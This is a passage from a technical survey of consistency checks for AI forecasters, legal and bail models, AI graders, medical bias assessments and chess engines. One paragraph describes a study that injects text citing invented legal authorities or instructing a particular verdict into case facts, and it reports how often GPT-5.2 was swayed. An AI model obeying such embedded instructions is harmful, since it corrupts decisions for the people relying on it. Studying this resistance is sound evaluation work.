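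They started with 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote three kinds of related question:

- **Complements:** the opposite of the original question, as in the negation check.
- **Partitions:** at least two alternatives to the original event, such that exactly one event in the set must happen. All the probabilities must sum to one.
- **Nested events:** a series in which each event implies the next, as in the consequence check. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%.

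A language model rejected invalid sets, and the researchers then checked 50 accepted sets of each kind by hand. They found no mistakes, so, with 95% confidence, at most 5.8% of the accepted sets of each kind were invalid. Even if 5.8% of the complement pairs were invalid, the two forecasts in each invalid pair would have to add up to about 90 percentage points more or less than 100% to account for all the complement error in the table below.

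| Relation | What the score measures | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Squared distance between the sum and one | 0.047 |
| Partitions | Squared distance between the sum and one | 0.224 |
| Nested events | Average fall between neighbouring events, where the probability should stay level or rise | 0.019 |

The square root makes the first two scores easier to interpret. A forecaster would get the same complement score if every pair missed a sum of one by 22 percentage points, and the same partition score if every set missed it by 47 points. For nested events, the forbidden falls in probability average 1.9 points per neighbouring pair, counting pairs in the right order as zero.

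These averages do not measure how often the forecaster failed. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so the complement score would be the same if one pair in 20 missed by 97 points and the rest were perfect. Finding the failure rate would require a count of violations, like the counts from 2023 and 2024.

Partitions probably score worse partly because they contain more forecasts. If a forecaster overestimates each of four events by 12 percentage points, the forecasts sum to 1.48 instead of 1. The type of question also matters, since partition errors were larger on questions from datasets such as economic statistics, while complement errors were larger on questions from prediction markets.

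Yuan and colleagues also ran the forecaster ten times on every question and averaged the answers, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the error was random. Averaging ten independent runs should remove 90% of the random part of a squared error and leave the non-random part unchanged. It reduced the complement error by 76% and the partition error by 21%, so random variation accounts for about 85% of the complement error (76/90) but only about 24% of the partition error (21/90).

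A single answer from this forecaster contains both kinds of error. Averaging many runs makes complements sum to nearly one, but partitions are still off by about 41 points on the same root-mean-square measure.

Web search may be one source of the variation. The forecaster searches and reasons separately for each question, and Yuan and colleagues note that two related forecasts can rely on different evidence. For example, the forecaster might base its estimate mainly on party politics when asked whether a candidate will win by 1%, and mainly on the economy when asked whether the same candidate will win by 5%.

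In August 2026, de Neufville wrote that AI forecasters "now understand probabilities add to 100%". That is compatible with these results, because GPT-5.1 almost certainly could have stated the rule but answered each question without seeing its answers to the others.

### Other measurements from 2026

Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on their questions about stock returns. For each set of forecasts, they measured the largest correction any forecast needed to make the set consistent. This averaged 0.2 percentage points for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216.

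A consistency test can therefore detect differences between models that an accuracy test of the same size would miss. Andrews and Sarkar found a statistically clear difference in consistency for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, but a clear difference in accuracy for only 32.

They also provide better evidence that complex relations expose more errors. Inconsistency rose when they added questions about two stocks jointly to questions about each stock separately. To rule out an effect of the larger number of questions, they ran another comparison with that number held fixed, and answers to the sets with richer logical connections were again less consistent.

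More information did not always make GPT-OSS-120B more consistent. Naming the company made the model less consistent, and adding a news headline made it considerably less consistent. Giving it a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more consistent, but telling it to do the counting itself made it much less consistent, possibly because a model that counts afresh in every session makes different mistakes each time.

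Newer models can update probabilities well. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models starting probabilities and a series of experimental results, some about invented classes of protein. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the updated probabilities exactly in the simpler problems, and when they could run code, they came close in problems that have no exact solution.

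Those tasks supply the numbers within one chat. For real forecasts, Filbry and colleagues ask related questions both in one chat and in separate chats. Asking in separate chats is the stricter test, because it shows whether all the answers could come from a single view of the world.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

All these tests assume that a question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the model says. A forecast that people act on, which researchers call a performative prediction, can break this assumption. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle these predictions, because it puts related questions to separate copies of a model in parallel.

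Suppose the question is whether a bank will fail this month. If the public sees a forecast below 30%, customers stay calm and the chance of failure is 5%. If the public sees a forecast of 30% or more, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Let *g*(*p*) be the probability of failure after a forecast of *p* becomes public. A forecast is a fixed point if

*g*(*p*) = *p*,

which means that it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. Here there are two fixed points, 5% and 90%. A forecast of 50% is not one, because publishing it would raise the chance to 90%.

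An evaluator asks two copies of the model the same question in different words. One answers 5% and the other 90%. The copies fail the paraphrase check by a wide margin, yet either answer would be accurate if it were the one customers read. The usual argument that at least one must be wrong does not apply, because the outcome depends on which answer people see.

Copies can also disagree when there is only one fixed point. Suppose a traffic jam has an 80% chance of happening if there is no public forecast, and every 10 percentage points in a public forecast lower that chance by 6 points because some drivers stay at home. Then *g*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*. Publishing a forecast of 80% would lower the chance to 32%. The only fixed point is 50%, where the forecast equals the chance that results from publishing it. A copy that assumes nobody will read its answer should say 80%, and a copy that assumes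 drivers will read it should say 50%.

The test itself can also affect the event being forecast. Suppose a company asks a model how likely a merger is to succeed and will go ahead only if the model's forecasts pass a consistency check. The model's answers then affect whether the merger happens. Fluri and colleagues regard this problem as critical for superhuman models used for high-stakes decisions.

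An evaluator can avoid some of these cases by choosing events that forecasts hardly affect, such as sprint records. For other events, the evaluator can specify in the question that the forecast will remain private, or which forecast the public will see. Every copy then has the same ground truth, so the ordinary checks work again, but they measure consistency only under the stated assumption. If people will act on the real forecast, the evaluator must still find out which fixed point the model would choose and whether the people relying on it would want that one.

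## Legal decisions and other judgments without an agreed answer

Bail decisions often lack an answer key, so an evaluator might use real judges' decisions instead. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that when a court has detained a suspect, the court's decision is the only thing to compare a model's answer with.

Judges disagree too often for their decisions to serve as an answer key. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions from the Texas county that includes Houston. Two similar cases got the same outcome 76% of the time when one judge decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different judges did. A model that copied one judge perfectly would therefore often be marked wrong if it were graded against another judge's decisions.

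### Agreed principles instead of agreed verdicts

Two bail cases might be identical except that the suspect in the second has one more past conviction. A strict judge refuses bail in both, a lenient judge grants it in both, and a judge in between grants it only in the first. Hardly anyone would defend refusing bail in the first and granting it in the second.

The definition of a consistency check needs only a small change to cover this. Let *S* be the set of standards that someone could reasonably defend, and let *s*(*x*) be the decision that standard *s* gives in case *x*. The evaluator needs relations such that, for every *s* in *S*,

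*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⟹ *Q*(*s*(*x*₁), *s*(*x*₂)).

If *P* holds and the model's answers break *Q*, no standard in *S* produces both answers. "Wrong" then means that nobody could reasonably defend the two decisions together, even if some people would defend each one separately.

Such a principle rules out very little. When decisions are yes or no, the rule about criminal records allows three of the four possible combinations of decisions, and a model that refuses bail to everyone never breaks it.

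### The bail test

Fluri and colleagues tested this rule on GPT-3.5-turbo. They used records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a suspect is to reoffend. For each of 1,560 suspects, they created five worse records and five better ones by changing one or two of these items:

- the current charge, from a misdemeanour to a felony or the reverse
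- the number of past crimes
- the number of juvenile misdemeanour charges
- the number of juvenile felony charges

The researchers told the model to consider several factors and then answer yes or no on whether to release the suspect on bail. The model sometimes remained undecided, which they counted as an answer between yes and no. They counted the model's answers about a suspect as inconsistent if any altered record moved the answer in the wrong direction.

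| Temperature | Inconsistent suspects | Yes became no after the record improved | No became yes after the record got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 (5.0%) | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 21 (1.35%) | 1 | 1 |

Most of the inconsistencies involved an undecided answer. Fluri and colleagues argue that even one case in which a suspect would be better off with more crimes is unacceptable in real use.

The 5% is a share of suspects, each of whom had ten altered records. If every inconsistent suspect had only one failed comparison, 0.5% of all comparisons failed.

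The lower rate at temperature 0.5 is odd, because more randomness usually makes answers less consistent. In their forecasting tests, Fluri and colleagues combined six answers at that temperature and three at temperature 0. If they did the same here, that could explain part of the difference.

Both rates are far below those in the forecasting tests. Fluri and colleagues think this is because a bail record contains only a few items, so a model can apply a simple rule. A model that applies such a rule can be consistent even if the rule is legally unsound.

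### Can a worse record ever help?

Earlier researchers had used the same records to ask people and language models whether a suspect would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead because they were less sure how an extra crime affects the chance of reoffending. They consider it unlikely but possible that, beyond some number of crimes, one more lowers that chance, in which case a model would be right to lower its prediction. Granting bail because of an extra crime seemed clearly unfair to them. They also tried the reoffending question and found similar inconsistencies.

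Real judges sometimes treat unfavourable information about a suspect as a reason for release. Manchanda and colleagues found that some judges released people with pending felony charges because they reasoned that the ongoing case would ensure punishment for any new offence. Some also released people whom immigration authorities had asked to have held, because they expected those authorities to take over.

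These exceptions do not directly undermine the 2023 results, since none of the altered records added a pending case or a hold. But they show that the rule should apply only when the extra item does not bring in another authority that restrains the suspect.

The rule is close to a hard check for the number of past crimes but less certain for the type of charge. A felony is legally more serious than a misdemeanour, but bail also depends on how dangerous the suspect is. A judge could reasonably worry more about a misdemeanour assault on a partner than about felony fraud. Manchanda and colleagues describe two family assaults of the same legal class where the judge granted release in only one because of how violent the attacks were. Fluri and colleagues report one total for all four items, so readers cannot exclude the weaker cases.

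An altered record has a great advantage over a comparison of real cases, because the evaluator writes the whole record and so hidden details cannot explain a contradiction. About 18% of the Texas decisions did not fit any simple rule that otherwise described the judge well. Manchanda and colleagues read the files of 100 of these decisions and traced every one to a form error or to information that their data lacked.

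### The same idea on simpler models

Christakis and four co-authors had tested the reoffending version in 2022, as part of their work on *k*-safety properties, which are requirements that apply across *k* runs. They trained a small neural network and a decision tree on the COMPAS data and wrote 12 properties. One is that the predicted risk must not fall when the number of felonies rises. They tested each property 5,000 times. The neural network broke seven properties and the decision tree broke six.

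The two models were almost equally accurate, at 74% and 72%, but the neural network produced about 960 distinct violations and the decision tree about 295.

Six properties held in every test, counting similar ones for models that decide on credit. For four of them, the model almost never used the input that the property concerns. A model that ignores a suspect's history of reoffending cannot change its output in the wrong direction because of it, so it passes without having learned anything about that history.

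### Rewording one fact in a human rights case

A verdict should not depend on how the facts of the case are worded, whatever the right verdict is. Fluri and colleagues tested this on their classifier of human rights violations, which reads a list of facts from a case at the European Court of Human Rights. The classifier is built on LEGAL-BERT, a language model trained on legal texts, and agreed with the court on 81.6% of test cases.

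They took 500 cases and ran two experiments. In the first, they picked ten facts at random from each case, had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase each fact in three ways, and replaced one fact at a time with a paraphrase. They checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. The verdict rarely changed when a fact was reworded.

In the second, they looked at the classifier's internal attention weights, which set how much each fact contributes to the result, and paraphrased only the fact with the largest weight. This flipped the verdict in half the cases where the classifier had found no violation, and in 7% of those where it had found one.

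The classifier's test scores show a similar bias towards finding violations. It caught 93% of real violations, but its accuracy and precision imply that it also reported a violation in about four in ten cases without one, and that only about a quarter of its verdicts were "no violation". If the 500 cases are typical, rewording the most important fact flipped about 18% of all verdicts.

With access to the weights, the search needed far fewer tests. Without it, an evaluator could find the same contradictions by paraphrasing every fact in turn, but a case with 40 facts and three paraphrases of each would take 120 tests instead of three. The random experiment looked reassuring partly because most facts have little effect on the verdict. Like the genetic search in chess, the targeted experiment finds weak points but does not show how often ordinary rewording would change a verdict.

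The paraphrases may also have confused the classifier with wording that would not confuse a lawyer. In the example Fluri and colleagues give, "the first applicant" becomes "the primary petitioner". The classifier learned from documents that constantly repeat the court's standard terms, and those documents may have contained few examples of the alternatives.

### Hard legal questions asked twenty times

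In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used the simplest input relation, in which the two questions are identical. They took 500 decisions of the US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 change the names and summarise each case in five paragraphs, with the best arguments for both sides. They then asked each of three models 20 times, at temperature 0, which party should win each case. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same.

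| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Accuracy is close to chance, as one would expect for cases that divided the judges. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate, but their instability rates differ by a factor of four. The reasoning model o1, which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could run only at temperature 1, was unstable on 14 of 50 questions. All four models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

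The number of repeats affects these rates. If a model gives the less common answer 5% of the time, that answer has a 64% chance of appearing in 20 runs, but less than a 10% chance of appearing in two.

A legal expert then read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found none of the analyses unsound. The answers differed because the model had given the competing arguments different weight on different runs. One question depended on whether a restriction on advertising went further than necessary, which could be argued either way.

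So there may be no legal error in either answer, but two people with identical cases would get different results by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to a Virginia judge who settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench, although either parent might have had a good claim. This instability is a serious fault if someone wants a model to decide cases, but for someone who wants to know what the law is, it mostly shows that the question is open.

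### Details that should matter and details that should not

An evaluator can change a detail that the law treats as irrelevant instead of repeating the same case. Hu, Xue and colleagues did this with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments in *LLMs on Trial* (2025). They produced 177,100 versions of the facts by varying 65 features, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, the level of the court and whether the trial was broadcast. They left out cases where a feature could be legally relevant, as the defendant's occupation could be in a bribery case.

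At temperature 0, changing a feature changed the outcome in roughly 15% to 18% of cases, averaged over 15 models. Some of these changes are probably random, because models often contradict themselves on identical questions. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested whether sentences moved systematically in one direction, and found significant bias in 14 of the 15 models. For example, when the defendant's sex made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences.

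Models whose outcomes changed more often had fewer significant biases, perhaps because random variation hid them. Models that came closest to the sentences judges actually gave had more of these biases. Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn the biases of human judges. If so, scoring models against real sentences would partly reward them for reproducing those biases, whereas the altered-case test counts the biases as faults.

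A model could pass every test of this kind by ignoring the facts and giving every defendant the same sentence. An evaluator can prevent this by also making changes that should alter the result, as Chen, Cai and colleagues did in *Which Changes Matter?* (2026). They asked GPT-5.2 which Chinese criminal statutes applied to a case, and in some versions they changed a legally relevant fact, such as whether the defendant acted intentionally. GPT-5.2 changed its answer about 74% of the time, though this score counts any change, including one to the wrong statute.

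In other versions, the right answer stayed the same, but the text included attacks that cited invented legal authorities or gave instructions to reach a particular verdict. GPT-5.2 kept exactly the same set of statutes only 5.7% of the time. The figure is so low because of these attacks, and it measures resistance to manipulation rather than the effect of ordinary rewording. Chen and colleagues also built a system in which a logic solver checks whether the facts meet each statute's conditions. This system changed its answer about 84% of the time when it should have, and kept its answer 26% of the time under attack.

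### AI models that grade answers

Developers often use one AI model to grade the answers of others, for example by asking it which of two essays is better. People may disagree about the essays, but they can agree that the grader's choice should not depend on the order in which it reads them.

To test this, an evaluator asks the grader to compare A with B and then B with A. A grader that always picks the first answer fails every time, and one that picks at random fails half the time. Even a grader that favors the first answer only in close contests can distort a comparison. Suppose two models compete on 100 questions. Each clearly wins 35, and in the other 30 the grader picks whichever answer comes first. A developer who always lists its own model first will report a win by 65 to 35. If the developer runs both orders and counts contradictory results as ties, the score is 35 wins each and 30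 ties.

A grader's preferences should also not run in a circle. If it prefers answer A to B and B to C, it should not prefer C to A, because then no answer is the best. Three comparisons without ties can come out in eight ways, two of which are circles. A grader that tosses a coin for each comparison will therefore produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three answers on average, and evaluators can compare the observed rate with that baseline.

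A reasonable grading method can still produce circular preferences. For example, a grader who ranks three answers on three criteria, and in each pair prefers the answer that does better on more of them, may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Suppose a grader prefers whichever of two answers is better on at least two of three criteria: accuracy, brevity and clarity. A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Each comparison applies the method correctly, so the cycle proves an error only if the grader's instructions assume a single scale of quality. In either case, a developer who needs a ranking can't get one from these comparisons.

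A grader that gives each answer a fixed score separately, then picks the answer with the higher score, passes both checks automatically. So does a grader that always prefers the longer answer. Testing scores requires checks that depend on what the scores are supposed to measure. For example, adding a relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage.

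*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) automated the search for such relations. A language model reads the grading instructions, works out what a good grader must be able to do, and writes tests. In one test of a toxicity grader, the model added sentences that belittle a residents' group without swearing to a neutral summary about a neighbourhood energy programme. The toxicity score must not fall by more than a small allowance for random variation.

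A panel of AI models then decided whether each relation fitted the instructions, whether the new text made the intended change, and whether the relation applied to that text. The system produced 108 test types that fitted their grading criterion, across five criteria. The Judge Reliability Harness, an earlier tool that relies on test types written by people, produced seven. The new tests found faults under all five criteria, including professionalism and toxicity, where the older tool found none.

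Ludwick and Hsiao could compare their results with human labels for one criterion, faithfulness, which means whether a summary sticks to its source. They ranked 11 graders by how well the graders passed tests of faithfulness. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.85 with one based on a human-labelled benchmark, compared with 0.10 for the older tool. With 11 graders, chance would rarely produce a correlation above about 0.6, so the more consistent graders seem to be better on this criterion.

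### An overall judgment that must follow from its parts

Some judgments have an official procedure. Medical reviewers use RoB 2.0 to decide whether the way researchers ran a clinical trial could have distorted its results. A reviewer answers 22 factual questions in five areas, and a decision chart turns the answers in each area into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall rating is normally the worst of the five. Reviewers can dispute the answers, but the answers largely determine the ratings.

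In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), Huang, Tang and colleagues had ten language models make 626 of these assessments. The models answered the questions and also gave their own ratings, so the researchers could look for contradictions without knowing the correct rating.

| Requirement | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| The model skips follow-up questions exactly when its earlier answers make them irrelevant | 98.9% | 68.2% |
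| The rating for an area matches the chart | 87.6% | 51.4% |
| The overall rating equals the worst area rating | 100% | 94.2% |
| The whole assessment contains no contradiction | 45.1% | 0% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model on every row except the third. Its drop from 87.6% to 45.1% is mostly the result of requiring all five ratings in an assessment to match the chart. Its ratings matched 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of the time in the five areas. If errors in different areas were independent, all five would match in 47% of assessments, and the actual figure was 46.75%. Most of the mismatches were in the area with the 58% rate, which concerns departures from the planned treatment.

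The perfect scores in the third row are somewhat suspect. Under RoB 2.0, reviewers should also raise the overall rating when several areas give some concern, but the formula that Huang and colleagues use omits this rule. A model that correctly raised a rating would fail their check, and the three models that scored 100% never raised one. A sound check would require only that the overall rating be at least as severe as the worst area rating. Even the chart's results are only proposed ratings under RoB 2.0.

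Experts had already rated these trials, so Huang and colleagues could also check whether a model's own rating or the chart's was more often right when the two disagreed. Two of their tables for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 contradict each other if they cover the same set of answers. In one, the model's own ratings and the chart's are almost equally accurate, at about 55%. In the other, which covers 3,129 ratings, only the model's own rating was right in 974 cases and only the chart's in 245, which would make the model's own ratings 23 percentage points more accurate.

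## What a failed check shows

If a consistency rule is sound and applies to the questions, a violation proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong. An evaluator can often also calculate the minimum amount of error the answers must contain.

### How much error there must be

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 cases and one rewording of each, and 120 of the pairs get two different labels. Both versions of a case have the same correct label, so each of these pairs contains at least one mistake. At least 120 of the 2,000 answers are therefore wrong, or 6%. In general, if a fraction *v* of equivalent pairs get different labels,

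error rate ≥ *v*/2.

When there are only two possible labels, the error rate is exactly *v*/2 plus the share of pairs in which both labels are wrong. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) states this formula for two classifiers that label the same case, and it also holds for one classifier that labels two versions of a case. If the classifier above also gets both versions wrong in another 50 pairs, the check misses those pairs because their labels match, and the real error rate is 11%.

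The formula assumes that no input appears in more than one pair. If an evaluator compares one original with ten rewordings and the model mislabels only the original, all ten pairs disagree, although only one answer in eleven is wrong. The limit also applies to the originals and rewordings combined, so all the mistakes could be in the rewordings. If these are odd sentences that no user would write, the model might still be right about every ordinary case.

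The same arithmetic applies to human judges. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) discusses a set of more than 5,000 human judgments about which of two chatbot answers is better. The judges agreed 80% of the time. If every comparison has a correct answer, 20% disagreement means that the judges were wrong at least 10% of the time on average. The 10% figure does not apply if some comparisons are a matter of taste, with no correct answer.

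Sometimes the totals alone show that some judgments are wrong. The people who built that dataset graded 25 comparisons and preferred the second chatbot's answer in 10 of them, while GPT-4 preferred it in 18 of the same 25. The two sets of judgments must differ on at least 8 comparisons, so at least 8 of the 50 judgments were wrong, again assuming that correct answers exist. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel uses such totals to detect that at least one AI grader in a group falls below a required standard.

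If two numerical estimates of the same quantity differ by *d*, at least one of them is off by *d*/2 or more. Both are off by exactly *d*/2 if the correct value is halfway between them, and any other value is further than that from at least one estimate. In one of Leela's worst violations, switching to an equivalent board changed its estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points, so at least one estimate was off by 34.5 points or more.

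### A correction that always helps the pair

Forecasts allow a stronger conclusion. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of *p* and its negation a probability of *q*, and the two sum to 1 + *d* instead of 1. Subtracting *d*/2 from each forecast makes them consistent. If the event happens, the total squared error was

(1 − *p*)² + *q*²

before the correction and

(1 − *p* + *d*/2)² + (*q* − *d*/2)²

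after it. The first total minus the second is

*d*(*p* + *q* − 1) − *d*²/2 = *d*² − *d*²/2 = *d*²/2.

If the event does not happen, *p* and *q* swap places and the result is the same. So the correction lowers the total squared error by *d*²/2 whether or not the event happens. For example, if both forecasts are 0.6, then *d* = 0.2, and changing both to 0.5 lowers the total by 0.02.

| Outcome | Forecasts | Squared error for the event | Squared error for its negation | Total |
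|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| The event happens | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The event does not happen | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| The event does not happen | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The guarantee applies only to the total error across both questions, so a user who cares about just one of them has no guarantee that its forecast will improve. If the event happens, lowering its forecast from 0.6 to 0.5 made that forecast worse, and the total error fell only because the other forecast improved by more.

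Yuan and colleagues describe a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts can't both be right, because a win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest correction that makes them consistent changes both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it worse, but the two forecasts together are still closer to the truth.

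They also tried this kind of correction on their GPT-5.1 forecaster, moving each set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set. They measured accuracy only on the original questions, not the related ones, so improvement was not guaranteed, but the Brier score improved by 2.8%. A language model they trained to reconcile the forecasts improved it by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when they withheld the forecaster's reasoning from the model. That reasoning can help to show which forecast to change, which can't be determined from the inconsistent forecasts alone.

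The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1970s that every inconsistent set of forecasts has a correction of this kind. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) describes his two definitions of coherence, or consistency with the rules of probability. One requires that nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against the forecasts, and the other requires that no other set of forecasts has a lower total squared error in every possible outcome. The definitions are equivalent, so if someone could make a guaranteed profit by betting against a model's forecasts, another set of forecasts would be more accurate in every possible outcome.

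A graph shows why, with the forecast for the event on one axis and the forecast for its negation on the other. The only possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the consistent forecasts lie on the line between them. The pair (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving to that point reduces the squared distance to each end of the line by the squared length of the move. This is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is the guaranteed gain.

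*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves the result for any finite number of related events and for every proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring forecasts that rewards people for stating the probabilities they believe. It also proves the converse, that no other set of forecasts scores better than a consistent set in every outcome.

The guaranteed gain can be small compared with the total error. When the GPT-5.1 forecaster gave probabilities for a question and its complement, the squared difference between their sum and one averaged 0.047. Correcting each pair would therefore lower the squared error by about 0.012 per forecast. The forecaster's Brier score on the original questions was 0.152, so if it was about as accurate on the complements, the guaranteed gain is roughly 8% of its score. The rest of the score comes from errors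 that this check does not detect and from events that nobody could have predicted with certainty.

### Other explanations to rule out

Before calling a violation an error, an evaluator should consider five other explanations.

| Explanation | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are not related as claimed | Two paraphrases describe different events | Read the questions in the violating sets |
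| The rule is unsound | A correct answer can break it | Search for counterexamples |
| The evaluator misread an answer | After a forced move, a script forgets that Leela now scores for the other player, and records 0.3 and −0.3 as a difference of 0.6 | Compare the recorded scores with the raw output |
| The answers vary at random | The model contradicts itself on identical questions | Repeat the same question |
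| The search stopped too early | An engine has found a checkmate on one board but not yet on its mirror image | Run the search for longer |

The model may have made no mistake if the inputs are unrelated, the rule is unsound, or the evaluator misread an answer. Random variation and an unfinished search, by contrast, explain why the model gave a wrong answer. The answer is still wrong, and a user who asks once or stops the search at the same point will get it.

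Unsound rules can look convincing. One published chess test assumes that replacing a player's rook with a queen can never make that player's position worse, since a queen can make every move a rook can and more. The rule fails when White has a king on c5 and a rook on b6, and Black has only a king on a8 and must move. Black's king can step to a7, and White will eventually win. If the rook were a queen, Black would have no legal move but would not be in check, so the game would be a draw by stalemate. A perfect engine would therefore break the rule by rating White's position worse with the queen than with the rook.

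A person can break a rule of rational choice while consistently following a different rule. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig retell an example about a polite dinner guest who takes an apple when two are left but takes nothing when only one is left. This breaks the standard rule that removing an option a person did not pick should not change their decision. But the guest is consistently following the rule of not taking the last piece.

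### The Stockfish dispute

*Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues, 2023) tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions. It found sizeable deviations for every relation tested and presented them as evidence of problems in the engine.

Martin and colleagues repeated the tests. The original study had set the search depth to 10, which means that Stockfish looked about 10 half-moves ahead. At that depth, the new results were very close to the old ones. When White and Black swapped set-ups, the evaluations differed by more than a tenth of a pawn in about 31% of cases, and by more than a whole pawn in about 10%. (The researchers also required a minimum relative difference, so that a small change in a huge advantage would not count.)

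But depth 10 is shallow for Stockfish. Martin and colleagues interviewed four titled players, including two grandmasters, who all said it was not enough for any purpose. Several use a depth of 25 or 30. The original dataset also contained many random positions, endgames and checkmate puzzles, which differ from those in ordinary play. Martin and colleagues therefore varied the depth and the positions separately.

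| Test | Average change in side-swap violations, compared with the original test |
|---|---|
| Original positions, depth 15 or 20 | Up by 6.9 percentage points |
| Positions from real games only, depth 10 | Almost none, but far fewer large differences |
| Positions from real games only, depth 20 | Down by 7.7 percentage points |

On the original positions, a deeper search made violations more common for side swaps and recommended moves and only slightly less common for the other two symmetries, although the researchers had expected it to reduce them. The rate fell sharply only when they combined a deeper search with realistic positions. In searches to depth 20 on 21,000 positions from the website Lichess, reflecting the board caused violations in 3.4% of cases on average, and in almost none when the researchers ignored differences below 0.3 of a pawn.

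This may be partly because a deeper search finds more forced checkmates, sometimes on only one of two equivalent boards. In another experiment on random positions, increasing the depth from 10 to 20 reduced the median difference from 0.10 to 0 but raised the average from 3.23 to 3.66, because most differences shrank or disappeared while a few became very large.

Violations can also appear at one search depth and disappear at a greater one. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish at depth 20 gave one side an advantage of 0.66 pawns. After a side swap, it put the same advantage at 2.17 pawns. The two evaluations had been close at every depth from 12 to 19, and were close again from 25 to 30. Martin and colleagues also ran Stockfish on 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each. In every case it reached a depth after which no more violations appeared.

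To find out why Stockfish's results differed between a board and its reflection, Martin and colleagues examined the program. Stockfish lists the legal moves in an order that depends on where the pieces stand, so reflecting the board changes the order. It skips a line of play once it has found that a better alternative exists. The order therefore affects which lines it skips, and it can search two equivalent boards differently. Martin and colleagues changed the program to examine corresponding moves in the same order on both boards, and counted how many of the differences disappeared completely.

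| Positions | Depth 10 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.4% | 10.0% |
| Lichess | 64.5% | 4.9% |

Move order explains most of the differences at depth 10, but this is much less clear at depth 20, where it explains about half of them if differences below 0.4 of a pawn count as equal. At depth 20, Stockfish also found a checkmate on only one of the two boards in over 3% of random positions and 0.4% of Lichess positions. Using the same move order removed about half of these large differences. Martin and colleagues could not explain the rest, which make up about 2% of random positions and 0.2% of Lichess positions. They suspect that many are positions where one side is already winning easily, so the exact score hardly matters.

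They conclude that the discrepancies are a feature and not a bug. Making the move order the same on equivalent boards would slow Stockfish down without making it play better. Its developers select for playing strength. According to the project's announcement of version 15, they tested nearly 13,000 changes by having versions of the engine play each other, and kept the best 200.

This behavior is better described as a side effect that the developers have good reason to tolerate than as a feature, since nobody wants an engine to miss a checkmate because of how it lists the moves. The evidence that it is harmless is strong for realistic positions and deep searches, but weaker for unusual positions, where many violations remained after a deeper search.

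### A wrong number, a faulty program and a bad decision

The claims that a number is wrong, that the program is faulty, and that the system will act badly each need different evidence. Separating them resolves much of the disagreement about what a failed check shows.

A failed check can prove that at least one of a model's answers is wrong if the evaluator has ruled out an invalid question set, an unsound rule and a misread answer. If Stockfish reports a forced checkmate on one board and a small advantage on its mirror image, at least one evaluation is wrong, even if the programmers designed the search sensibly.

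A program is faulty only if it fails to meet some standard. If Stockfish gives equivalent boards different scores at depth 10, that is a bug if its developers promised equal scores, but not if it is only supposed to play as well as possible in limited time. A language model has no short specification, so an evaluator who wants to call it faulty should first say what it was required to do. For example, a company might require that a forecaster's probabilities for an event and its negation sum to between 0.98 and 1.02.

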